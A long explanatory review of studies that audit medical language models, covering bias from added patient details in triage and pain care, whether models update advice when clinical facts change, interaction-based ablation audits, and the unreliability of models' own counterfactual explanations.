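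Typing errors and added spaces serve here as rough examples of benign edits, although Gourabathina and colleagues included them to imitate patients with little English or little computer experience. The researchers interpret the results as a sign of general brittleness and do not claim that any given edit reliably shifts advice in one direction.

Some of the changes in advice were potentially harmful. Judged against clinicians' answers, the models wrongly switched to advising self-care about four percentage points more often, averaged over the edits, than resampling would produce. But overall accuracy did not fall, which suggests that other changes corrected mistakes. A separate experiment used 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, some of them presented as conversations with a simulated patient. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every edit tried, including a change to capital letters.

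In the paper's most quoted finding, the models made about 7 percent more errors for female patients than for male ones after the researchers added extra spaces. This finding is weaker than it sounds because it is an ordinary comparison of subgroups. The women and men were different people with different complaints, so the mix of cases could account for some of the gap. The coding of the answers is also a weak point, because the researchers used the same small Llama model to write four of the nine edits and judge them all, though they checked its work by hand.

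### One added phrase in children's triage

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* tested ten open models on the Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The main test set was 352 well-documented visits to a children's emergency department. Each model first rated the unaltered record. Software then added one phrase at a time, such as "Requires interpreter at triage", and the model rated the record again. The 39 phrases covered 18 topics, and the prompt listed nearly all of those topics as ones to ignore.

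With ŷᵢ₀ for the model's first rating of case i and ŷᵢⱼ for its rating after the software adds phrase j, the change is

ΔESIᵢⱼ = ŷᵢⱼ − ŷᵢ₀

A positive value means that the model now rates the child as less urgent, which the paper counts as an undertriage shift. A negative value is an overtriage shift. Both shifts are measured from the model's first answer, not the correct one. If a model first rates a child as too urgent and then moves to the right level after a phrase is added, the audit still records an undertriage shift.

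The base model Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating in 16.02 percent of comparisons, and a version fine-tuned on triage cases did so in 5.27 percent. Averaging the paper's phrase-by-phrase results gives somewhat higher figures, about 20 and 6 percent, and the paper does not explain the difference. Two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and the medically trained MedGemma-27B-IT, changed their ratings more often, at 40.75 and 41.18 percent.

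Random variation between runs explains almost none of these rating changes. In five reruns of the unedited records, seven of the ten models gave identical ratings every time. Another model, MedGemma-4B-PT, was consistent in fewer than 4 percent of cases, so the researchers dropped it from the bias tests. But consistency across reruns is a poor guide to consistency under edits. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT never varied between reruns, yet it changed its rating 72 percent of the time when the software added a phrase about race or language.

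The harder problem is that the baseline lacks the "Additional Patient Context" field. The base Qwen model's results show how much this matters.

| Added phrase (base Qwen2.5-7B) | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 19.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 19.0% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
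| Commercial insurance | 19.9% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Uninsured | 19.6% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Telling the model that a child speaks English or lives in a stable home changed the rating in almost one case in five. A reader of an American hospital record would assume these facts anyway, so part of the change probably comes simply from adding a field. A tester can largely cancel this effect by comparing two phrases on the same topic, since both add a field.

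Housing gives the clearest result. Describing a child as homeless changed almost the same share of ratings as describing the child as stably housed, but in the opposite direction. The table implies that at least 15 percent of the children received a more urgent rating when described as homeless than when described as stably housed. The any-change column alone would suggest that housing made no difference.

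Describing a child as White or Black raised and lowered urgency ratings in similar proportions. The totals therefore give little sign that the model treats one group as more urgent, although opposite effects in different children could cancel out. Both insurance phrases mostly lowered urgency, so the model seems to react mainly to the mention of insurance and less to whether the child is insured. Confirming these interpretations would require comparing the paired phrases for each child, along with a neutral entry in the same field.

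The fine-tuned model reacted less to almost everything. It still raised the urgency in every case when the added phrase was an active seizure, so it was not simply ignoring the new field. When the software added that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend, the model lowered the urgency in 10.5 percent of cases, which is worrying because a crowded department doesn't make a child less ill.

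The researchers also repeated the audit on 245 triage cases in the style of the official handbook, and the fine-tuned model kept its rating about 96 percent of the time. They present this as a check on outside material. But the model's training data also included 245 handbook-style cases, and the researchers do not say whether these are the same ones.

### Names in place of labels

A model may respond more carefully to a description such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", because developers train models to take care with race and sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) therefore presented the same patients in two ways, once with race and sex stated and once with only a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker.

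In their first study, Young and Matthews used six invented cases of acute pain and four open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a class of painkiller for patients of four races and both sexes. Young and Matthews paired each answer with the answer for a white man on the same case and the same seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness. The pilot cases had included the patient's own pain score, but two of the models copied it every time, so they removed it. With the score left in, an audit would have found no bias in those two models because they weren't assessing the pain.

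No difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, whether the prompts used labels or names. Ministral-3 14B changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.1 percent of pairs when the prompt was identical and only the seed changed (the noise floor), and in 18.8 percent when the stated race or sex changed as well.

Young and Matthews also calculated how large a difference they could have detected. With s for the standard deviation of the paired differences and n for the number of pairs, the smallest average difference that a test would find 80 percent of the time is

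d = 2.80 × s / √n

The factor combines 1.96, for a two-sided significance threshold of 5 percent, with 0.84, for an 80 percent chance of detection. For strong opioids, d ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and how the prompt conveyed identity. This range is optimistic because all the pairs came from only six cases. An analysis that treated each case as one observation could not rule out differences of about 20 points in opioid decisions.

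The second study therefore added the 50 cases from Q-Pain and extended the test to 24 configurations of 17 models. Again, none of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction across the whole study. Young and Matthews also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the whole confidence interval lies within a margin around zero. On the Q-Pain cases, these tests showed that every difference in pain rating was within half a point of zero. The results for opioid offers were less certain, as the tests could not show that 9 of 238 differences were within 10 points of zero.

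Six differences remained after a correction applied within single models. All six favored Black patients over white men and appeared when the prompt explicitly stated race. The largest rating difference among them was 0.17 points on the ten-point scale, too small to matter clinically.

Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. The study used two names for each group, and the gap was 0.13 points for Greg Baker but only 0.01 for Todd Walsh. If the probe had used only Greg Baker for white men, an effect of that name would have looked like an effect of race. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, and they offer the name effect only as a hypothesis.

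The study is only limited evidence that models are unbiased in general. One of the four models in the first study gave each case the same pain rating regardless of the random seed or the patient's identity, so its lack of bias on that measure is uninformative. In the Q-Pain cases, the expert's answer is always to offer the opioid, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them did so at least 95 percent of the time for white men, which left little room for a difference to appear. The task was also narrow, with one short prompt and a brief structured answer. *EQUITRIAGE*, an earlier audit by the same two researchers, found that swapping the patient's gender in emergency triage cases changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of answers across five commercial models.

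The recommended dose depended much more on the system than on the patient's identity. For the same white male patient, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6 percent of responses and another in 93 percent. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when run through a commercial service than when run as a compressed copy on a local machine, although the software and prompt format also differed. A hospital therefore cannot rely on an audit of the same model in someone else's set-up.

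This audit, the triage audit and *The Medium is the Message* did not include a control paraphrase that changed the text as much as the edit did. In MedPerturb, that control accounted for most of the apparent gender effects. The second name in each group partly serves as this control for Young and Matthews. No one has yet run an equivalent check for the effects of housing and language in triage.

### When is a detail irrelevant?

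Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the decision. Suppose the pneumonia patient were homeless. The antibiotic and dose should stay the same, but a doctor might reasonably admit her to hospital because she has nowhere to rest and perhaps nobody who would notice if she got worse. The same edit therefore tests both whether the drug advice stays the same (invariance) and whether the admission advice takes her circumstances into account (responsiveness). A tester who scores only whether the whole answer changed will count a reasonable decision to admit her as an error.

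The triage audit calls every change in the rating "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserves "potential bias" for changes caused by a non-clinical or clinically unjustified detail. It counts race, language, insurance, income and housing as non-clinical unless they alter the severity of the illness or the available history. An ambulance crew's advance call, a recent hospital stay or worries about safety at home may justify a more urgent rating.

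Concerns about safety at home can be hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. When the added phrase mentioned such concerns, the base Qwen model raised the urgency in 33 percent of cases, even though the prompt had told it to disregard this information. The increase may have been appropriate, because a triage nurse who hears that an injured child may be unsafe at home has good reason to act quickly. The fine-tuned model raised the urgency in fewer than 4 percent of these cases. That counts in its favor as stability, though a pediatrician reviewing the same records might see missed warnings.

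Sex and age are often clinically relevant. Studies usually remove cases in which they obviously matter, as Gourabathina and colleagues did with ovarian and prostate cancer, but this leaves conditions that are more common in one sex or present differently between the sexes. Race can be clinically relevant too. One of Young and Matthews' six cases was a sickle cell crisis, and sickle cell disease is much more common among Black Americans. Leaving that case out did not change their conclusions.

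A statistical link between a group and an illness does not justify every change in advice. Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people, but an LGBTQIA+ patient who comes in with a sprained ankle has given no reason for a mental health assessment. The comparison with physicians supports calling the extra assessments in Omar and colleagues' study a bias. Extra care can also do harm, since invasive procedures have risks and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can be stigmatizing. The link between income and scans is easier to judge, because a patient's income is no reason to expect a different finding on a CT scan.

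Besides asking clinicians in advance, researchers can check the changes against what later happened to real patients. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues (2026) that did this. It found harmful changes in priority after mentions of psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, substance use and age, but not after mentions of race, language or insurance. Age is often relevant to triage, so even a clinically relevant detail can lead a model to the wrong priority.

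## Does the suggestion change when the clinical facts change?

Stability counts in a model's favor only if the model also changes its answer in the right direction when a relevant fact changes. A program that answers "doxycycline" to every prompt would pass every invariance test. Its flip rate would be zero after any change to a patient's insurance, housing, race or spelling, and so would its instability floor, but it would also suggest doxycycline for a broken wrist. The fine-tuned triage model responded correctly in one easy case, rating every child as more urgent after the software added an active seizure, but responding correctly to a changed test result deep in a long chart is harder.

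Comparing a model's answers with experts' answers also does not show whether the model used the clinical facts. Suppose a model recommends FOLFIRINOX, a chemotherapy combination, to everyone with pancreatic cancer. Its answer matches the experts' whenever they chose FOLFIRINOX, even though the patient's earlier treatment had no influence on it. Turk uses this example to argue that testers should also score how the answer changes between two versions of a case.

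### The Causal Sensitivity Score

Turk's Causal Sensitivity Score, published in May 2026, is based on 224 cases from tumour boards, meetings where cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. A typical chart is about 80,000 characters long. Turk fixed a list of twelve edits in five families before running any model. The edits change a biomarker (a measurable feature of the tumour that guides the choice of drug), add a note that an earlier treatment failed, delete mentions of a biomarker, add or remove an operation, or change the stage of the cancer.

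For the HER2 edit, which applies to breast and stomach cancers, the model scores 1 if it drops every HER2-targeted drug, 0.5 if it drops some of them or only hedges in its explanation, and 0 if those recommendations stay the same. A second language model assigns the score using the recommendations for both versions, the expected change and the scoring rule. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average over all pairs.

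For comparison, Turk used a coverage score, which measures how well a model's recommendations for the unedited chart match the treatments that oncologists had agreed on:

coverage = 0.6S + 0.2T + 0.15(1 − V) + 0.05P

The model lists a share S of the treatments the oncologists strongly agreed on and a share T of those they tacitly agreed on. V is the rate at which it recommends treatments they rejected, and P is the judge's rating of how plausible its other suggestions are.

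| Model | Coverage score | Causal Sensitivity Score | Biomarker changed (129 pairs) | Earlier treatment failed (269 pairs) | Biomarker deleted (80 pairs) | Surgery changed (306 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.504 | 0.779 | 0.406 | 0.082 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.523 | 0.770 | 0.316 | 0.119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.415 | 0.766 | 0.269 | 0.083 |
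| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.326 | 0.582 | 0.394 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.294 | 0.142 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.496 | 0.868 | 0.225 | 0.172 |

The table omits the cancer-stage family, which had only five pairs. Every model scored far higher when the changed fact was a failed treatment than when it was surgical history, where the best score was 17.2 percent.

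Turk describes the two overall rankings as nearly opposite. Their rank correlation is −0.49, where −1 means exactly reversed, but with six models a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance 36 percent of the time (p = 0.36). Much of the correlation comes from Grok, which ranks last on coverage and first on sensitivity. Without Grok, it falls to −0.1. The sensitivity ranking also depends on how many pairs each family supplied. If the four families in the table counted equally, GPT-5 would narrowly beat Grok on sensitivity, by 0.443 to 0.440, and would lead on both measures.

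GPT-5.4's low sensitivity score is a firmer result. The model matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on coverage but came last on sensitivity, and it stayed last when Turk had Claude Opus 4.7 judge every pair. Turk ran each version only once, at the default temperature, and reported neither an instability floor nor confidence intervals, so the small gaps between the models in the middle may be due to chance.

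The judge's scores for single cases are less reliable than the averages. Three medical professionals scored 100 pairs without knowing which model had produced the answers or what the judge had decided. The judge matched their majority verdict in 69 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 overall, 0.67 for changed biomarkers, 0.16 for surgery and 0.07 for deleted biomarkers. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all scores are the same, which may partly explain the low figure for surgery. The judge and the annotators agreed much more closely on averages (0.10 and 0.09 for surgery) because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Turk therefore advises against using the scores to judge single cases.

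### A fault in the model or in the chart?

One of the surgery edits deletes the chart entry for an operation, such as a mastectomy. Under the scoring rule, the model should then recommend drugs as the main treatment rather than as a follow-up to surgery. But if a later clinic note still describes the patient as "post-op", the chart contradicts itself, as the pneumonia patient's notes did when the old letter still mentioned a rash. A model that infers that the operation took place but its entry is missing will leave its recommendations unchanged and score 0, the same as a model that ignored the edit.

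Another edit inserts an operation, and in some cases the software added surgery meant to cure a cancer that had already spread. A careful doctor would suspect a mistake in the chart. Turk acknowledges that the scoring rule gives 0 to a model that rightly refuses to update in such cases. Such cases were common in the sample the annotators reviewed. They flagged 29 of the 49 surgery pairs as medically incoherent, though an objection from one of the three annotators was enough for a flag.

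Turk removed the flagged pairs to check whether the surgery scores stayed low. Twenty pairs remained, between one and five for each model, and the judge's average on them was 0.10, the same as on all 49. Turk concludes that the failure is not an artifact of incoherent cases, but twenty pairs are little evidence. On Grok's five pairs, the annotators' average score was 0.40, four times the judge's. The check removed only the patients who made no medical sense, so some of the remaining charts may contain half-finished edits. Turk leaves counting these to later work. The models may well have a real weakness with surgical history, but these data are not enough to estimate its size.

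Turk then repeated 100 of the surgery pairs with agents that had to fetch the chart section by section with a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 7.0 to 27.3 percent, GPT-5's from 6.5 to 23.5, Claude Opus 4.7's from 11.5 to 23.5 and Grok's from 17.0 to 23.0. GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 13.5 to 16.0, but it improved on 19 pairs and worsened on 13, a split that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's score stayed at 5.0 percent.

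All six agents opened the section on procedures at similar rates, so Turk suggests that GPT-5.4 finds the changed information but does not act on it. This is plausible, but the agents also had different prompts, and the software cut off long sections. The cut-off could have raised some scores, because an agent has less evidence against the edit if the clinic note that contradicts it is missing.

### Vital signs in intensive care

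*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) avoided the need for a judge by asking eight models for predictions that could be scored numerically. The models read 1,001 admission notes of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital and predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care. Each edit to a note changed one item: age, gender, ethnicity or one of six vital signs.

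Clinical guidelines supplied the expected direction for the vital signs. The researchers placed each value on a scale from −2 (very low) through 0 (normal) to +2 (very high). With s for the original value's position and s′ for the new one's, the change in severity is

Δs = |s′| − |s|

Raising a pulse from 89 to 120 beats a minute moves its score from 0 to +2, so Δs is 2. The predicted risk of death and length of stay should then both rise. The formula treats low and high values alike, so a change from a slow pulse of 45 to a fast one of 100 counts as no change in severity.

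The researchers ran every test on both the full notes and short templates that listed only the vital signs and demographic details. The table gives averages over the eight models after changes to vital signs.

| Prediction and type of note | Prediction changed | Shift in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Death, full note | 4.4% | 67.1% |
| Death, template | 21.9% | 87.9% |
| Length of stay, full note | 3.4% | 65.2% |
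| Length of stay, template | 29.0% | 81.0% |

Random shifts would go in the right direction about half the time, so the results on full notes are modest. The models did better on average than in single cases, because larger increases in severity generally raised the average predicted risk more. Of the demographic details, age had the strongest effect on the predicted length of stay, and gender and ethnicity had smaller effects.

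GPT-OSS-120B behaved much like a program that always gives the same answer, changing its prediction after only 1.6 percent of the edits. It had the highest accuracy in predicting death from the templates, 93 percent, but only 7 percent of the patients died, so a program that always predicted survival would have been just as accurate. The model's estimated risk still moved in the right direction in 82 percent of cases, so it was responding to the vital signs, but usually not enough to change its prediction.

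Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the influence of the vital signs. An edited number may also have less influence for a good reason, since a full note can describe a comfortable patient with a steady pulse, which is grounds to doubt a number that suggests otherwise.

Some of the edited numbers were hard to believe. The software drew new values evenly from each severity band, and the lowest band for oxygen saturation ran from 1 to 91 percent. About half the values in that band are below 50 percent, where a doctor would usually suspect a sensor fault. The software also changed the upper blood pressure number without changing the lower one, so the upper number could end up below the lower, which is physically impossible. The researchers acknowledge that the extreme bands can produce rare values. It may have been reasonable for a model to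 give such readings little weight.

### When a new finding should change the diagnosis or drug

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, measured directly how often models keep an outdated answer. They built 5,383 pairs of synthetic cases covering 49 diseases. In the second case of each pair, a language model replaced the findings that separate two similar diseases, so that the correct diagnosis became the competing one. Their main measure is

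trap rate = (pairs where the model gives the original diagnosis both times, correctly the first time) / (pairs where it diagnoses the original correctly)

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3 percent of the original cases correctly. Among those cases, it kept the old diagnosis after the edit in 51.9 percent of pairs, switched to the correct new one in 29 percent, and chose some other disease in the remaining 19 percent. Trap rates for the other existing models and agents ranged from 37 to 66 percent.

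These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable, and they did not report rerunning identical cases. A model that guessed between the two diseases would also keep the original diagnosis about half the time. A trap rate near 50 percent could therefore come from guessing or from fixation on the first answer, though in either case the model failed to use the new findings.

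*Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, 2026) tests drug choices with 2,015 items. Each item describes a patient and adds a complication, such as an allergy, another illness or an interacting medicine, that usually rules out a standard treatment. In some items the complication is only a tempting alternative drug and the standard treatment remains correct, so a model cannot do well by always switching. Six large models scored 62 to 69 percent, compared with 93 to 96 percent on MedQA.

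That gap does not measure how often the models failed to update their answers, because the two tests use different questions and Cho and colleagues did not compare each question with a version that left out the complication. The correct answers also come from a database of drug-disease links rather than from clinicians, and the database can be incomplete or out of date. A training experiment gives better evidence that knowing a fact differs from using it. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and answers raised its MedQA score from 90.1 to 92.1 percent but lowered its score on the treatment test from 62.5 to 61.1 percent. Training the original model instead on overlapping facts presented as treatment decisions raised its treatment score to 70.9 percent.

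### What a valid clinical edit needs

An edit has to change every statement linked to the fact under test. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) permits several small edits at once when a fact appears more than once or another statement contradicts the new version. Its software also checks that each passage to be changed matches the source word for word and occurs only once, which prevents edits that silently do nothing or change the wrong line. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) also targets groups of related findings and leaves the rest of the case unchanged.

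To change the pneumonia patient's penicillin allergy to "no known drug allergies", a tester has to edit the allergy list, the old letter about a rash and any earlier prescription that avoided penicillin because of the allergy. Removing a mastectomy would take much more work, since the pathology report, wound checks and follow-up scans all depend on it. *CausaLM* (2020) gives the example of a note that describes a patient's depression and the treatment the doctor suggested for it. Nobody can write a believable version that changes the depression but keeps the treatment. The more of the chart a tester has to rewrite, the larger the benign edit must be for a fair comparison. Some facts may have so many consequences that writing two separate patients from the start would be easier.

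The edited case must also be medically plausible. Four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 *MedEinst* pairs for plausibility, consistency and minimal editing, and 96.1 percent passed. Turk plans a filter that would stop the software from adding curative surgery to the charts of patients whose cancer has spread. Such a filter catches only the contradictions its designer anticipated, so clinicians should still read a sample of the finished charts, preferably without knowing what the tester changed.

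Edits written by a language model also need this review. *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) analyzed 672 failed attempts by models to make a minimal change that would alter the correct answer. In 385 of them, the change was too weak to alter the answer. In another 175, the model changed more of the case than necessary, and in 104 it restated the desired answer without changing the clinical facts.

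Clinicians also need to agree on which way the suggestion should change before anyone runs the model. For *ER-Reason* (2025), an emergency physician wrote each case, and two others independently rated, on a scale from −2 to +2, how every new finding should shift each possible diagnosis. A third reviewer settled disagreements. The format comes from script concordance tests, which medical educators have used for decades to assess how new information changes a decision. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* provides a public set of 750 such questions.

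Turk wrote the catalogue and scoring rules alone, and no clinician had independently reviewed them. This matters for the HER2 rule, for example, which requires the model to drop trastuzumab deruxtecan. US regulators approved that drug in 2022 for some advanced breast cancers with low levels of HER2. Pathologists had traditionally reported such tumours as HER2-negative, so a model that keeps the drug for one of these patients might be right. The rule also doesn't cover a model that recommended no HER2-targeted drug for the original chart and so has nothing to drop.

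Testers could instead derive the expected change from physicians' decisions. A responsiveness test could keep the cases in which the physicians' majority verdict changed between versions, whereas *Sense and Sensitivity* kept those in which it stayed the same. In that study, about three physicians judged each version, and none saw two versions of the same case, so ordinary disagreement between physicians could also change the verdict. A larger panel would be safer.

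The scoring rule needs to account for responses that point out contradictions in the chart. Turk plans to give half a point to a model that identifies an inserted event as incoherent and doesn't change its recommendations. An incomplete update also scores half a point, so a separate category would be more informative. A tester can also create a contradiction on purpose, for example by leaving the letter about the rash in the pneumonia patient's file and agreeing with clinicians beforehand that the right response is to ask about the allergy.

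## How can one find out which facts a suggestion depends on?

A responsiveness test starts from a fact that the tester already expects to matter, but a reviewer puzzled by a suggestion often has only the answer and a chart with dozens of facts. The reviewer can remove facts and rerun the model, which can take hundreds of runs for a single patient, or ask the model what would have changed its answer. Asking takes only one question, but the reply is also generated text and may not match what the model does when the facts change.

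### Removing findings singly and together

The simplest ablation deletes one fact at a time, but it fails when either of two facts is enough to produce the suggestion. Suppose the pneumonia patient's allergy appears in both the allergy list and the old letter about a rash. If the tester deletes either one, the other remains and the model still suggests doxycycline. A tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither entry mattered.

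Liao and colleagues tested combinations of findings for this reason. They split each case into short findings, listed the possible diagnoses with a letter for each, and told the model to reply with one letter. They then read the log probability of every letter. Their diagnostic margin is the lead of one diagnosis over its closest rival. With d for the diagnosis under audit, T for the findings left in the prompt and s(c, T) for the log probability of the letter for diagnosis c, the margin is

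v(T) = s(d, T) − max s(c, T), where the maximum covers every diagnosis c except d

A positive margin means d is the model's first choice. The margin is measured in natural logarithms, so at a margin of 1, d's letter is about 2.7 times as probable as the closest rival's, and at a margin of 4, about 55 times.

The interaction of a set of findings S is the part of the margin that the findings produce only in combination:

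I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S, including the empty one

Here |S| is the number of findings in S. For two findings, the formula gives the margin with both, minus the margin with each one alone, plus the margin with neither. The table shows the calculation for two invented cases, a diagnosis of pneumonia and the choice of doxycycline.

| Findings in the prompt | Pneumonia: cough and fever | Doxycycline: allergy list and old letter |
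|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 4 |
| Second only | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction | 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2 | 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 |

Cough and fever each raise the margin by 1 on their own, but together they raise it by 4, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate effects. In the doxycycline case, the interaction is negative because the two entries are redundant. Either one alone keeps the margin at 4, and deleting both lowers it to 0.

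The number of prompts needed to test every combination doubles with each added finding, so eight findings need 256 prompts and twenty need more than a million. Liao and colleagues selected six or eight findings from each case and ran every combination, but they analyzed interactions among at most three findings. For eight findings, that analysis needs only 93 of the 256 prompts.

### Which combinations made no clinical sense?

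The audit covered five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, four of them trained for medicine. It used 500 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset with structured fields for symptoms and history, and 200 each from CupCase and MedCase, which read more like case reports.

Most of what it found was reasonable. Between 46 and 52 percent of the total interaction strength, depending on the dataset, came from findings that favor a rival diagnosis or cancel each other out, as when evidence for pneumonia lowers the margin for asthma. Most of the rest plausibly supported the diagnosis under audit. A strong or negative interaction is therefore not necessarily an error, and someone with medical knowledge has to judge it.

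Five PhD-trained medical reviewers rated 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing which model had produced them or how the software had classified them. After settling their disagreements, they rated 111 as valid, 8 as questionable and 11 as invalid or shortcut-like. All 11 came from a group of 20 that the software had flagged because a negative finding, such as an absent symptom, seemed to raise support for a diagnosis. The reviewers accepted the other 9 in that group, so the flag alone was not a reliable sign that an interaction was invalid. Liao and colleagues deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an error rate for the models.

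In several of the invalid cases, "no recent travel" raised support for allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder). A lack of travel is no positive reason to suspect any of these three, although travel can matter to a diagnosis. In other cases, details about a rash raised support for a groin hernia.

Such a clinically senseless combination does not necessarily affect the diagnosis. In a follow-up on 86 DDXPlus records, the researchers removed the travel field, marked it as unspecified or changed it to recent travel, changing nothing else. Among cases that the model had originally diagnosed correctly, these edits changed the scores markedly 11.6 percent of the time where the audit had rated "no recent travel" as influential, compared with 5.6 percent where it had not. The correct diagnosis changed rank in only about 1 percent of runs in either group.

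A family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, had a much larger effect. When the researchers removed it from one case, Qwen's margin for that disease fell by 9.50, though its diagnosis stayed the same. In another example, BioMistral's margin fell by 6.13 and its first choice changed. Family history is relevant to the diagnosis, but the researchers suspect that the disease's name in the prompt acts as a shortcut that inflates the model's confidence.

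### What smaller audits miss

Liao and colleagues also checked how many of the 11 invalid interactions a smaller audit would have found. Examining single findings recovered none of them, and adding pairs recovered 4. Because all 11 came from the output of the three-way analysis, the comparison shows that smaller audits miss some interactions, but it cannot show that stopping at three findings is enough.

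The gap may also be narrower than it looks if testers remove one finding from the full case, which is the ablation most would try. The paper describes its single-finding version as "singleton or leave-one-out scoring", but the interaction formula compares one finding shown alone with none. Leaving one finding out is a different test, because it also removes every combination that includes that finding. In the cough and fever example, showing cough alone raises the margin by 1, while removing it from the full case lowers the margin by 3. Leave-one-out testing might therefore have detected some of the invalid combinations, but it would not have shown which other findings were involved.

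The result also depends on how a tester removes a finding. Deleting "no chest pain" does not assert chest pain, so a model that barely reacts to the deletion could still react strongly to the symptom itself. Liao and colleagues tried a third option on 200 cases, keeping the field but marking it "not specified". The number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen. Most of BioMistral's apparent misuse of evidence thus depended on text disappearing from the prompt.

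This method would be difficult to apply to everyday clinical software because it needs a fixed list of answers and access to token probabilities. Without those, a tester would have to estimate each margin from repeated runs. Running each of the 93 prompts twenty times would take 1,860 runs for one patient. The result also depends on which findings the tester selects. When Liao and colleagues chose the eight findings by other rules, only about half of the strongest interactions were the same, although the broad pattern held.

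### Asking the model what would change its answer

A doctor could instead ask the model what would have to be different for it to suggest amoxicillin. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation. To test it, they make the proposed change and run the model again in a new session. The session must be new because a model that can still see its first answer and explanation may simply stay consistent with them.

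In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) built a test in which they could check every reply exactly. One of their three datasets described heart patients by age, sex, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol, in 1,936 combinations. They asked each of seven models to predict heart disease for every combination, which showed where its prediction switched. For each patient, they then asked the model for a change that would reverse its prediction.

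A reply is valid if the prediction does reverse in the new session, and minimal if no smaller change would have reversed it. With z for the original patient, z′ for the model's proposal and z* for the nearest patient who receives the opposite prediction, the overshoot of a valid reply is

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

The distance d is the average change across the four features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. Suppose a model rates a man with a systolic pressure of 135 as likely to have heart disease, and its prediction switches at 128. The reply "if his pressure were 110" is valid but changes the pressure more than necessary. The reply "if it were 132" sounds more precise, but it is false because the prediction would not have switched yet.

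The models made both mistakes. When asked for any change that would alter the prediction, OpenAI's o3 gave a valid reply every time, but on the heart data it overshot by an average of 0.50, half the span of the dataset. In 34 percent of its replies it chose the patient at the extreme end of the data. Such a patient would receive a different prediction, but a doctor learns almost nothing from that. When asked for the smallest change, o3 gave valid replies only about 40 percent of the time, and across the seven models, between 10 and 19 percent of the replies on the heart data identified the smallest change that worked.

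Unstable predictions do not explain the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the prediction task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B on their income dataset, 91.4 percent of the invalid replies stayed invalid under every wording. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. A table of four features is much simpler than a patient's chart, which should have made the task easier.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, also found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactual reasoning. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the edits proposed by larger models more often changed those models' own decisions, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability. In the 2026 study, a prompt that guided the models with rationales made their edits smaller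 and closer to the evidence that people would point to. Those edits changed the models' decisions less often, so a reviewer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones.

### Rewriting an exam case

The 672 failed edits described earlier come from a medical version of this test by Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi. Six models each answered 150 MedQA questions. For each answer, the software picked the first option the model had not chosen and prompted the model to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the rewritten question.

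In one successful attempt, the question asked for a loading dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a man weighing 50 kilograms. MedGemma 27B answered 1,500 units. To reach the target answer of 3,000 units, it changed his weight to 100 kilograms, and it then gave that answer. In a failed attempt, GPT-4o mini had to edit the case of a man with an inflamed bowel so that its answer would change from one biopsy finding to another. It changed the patient's sex to female but gave the same answer.

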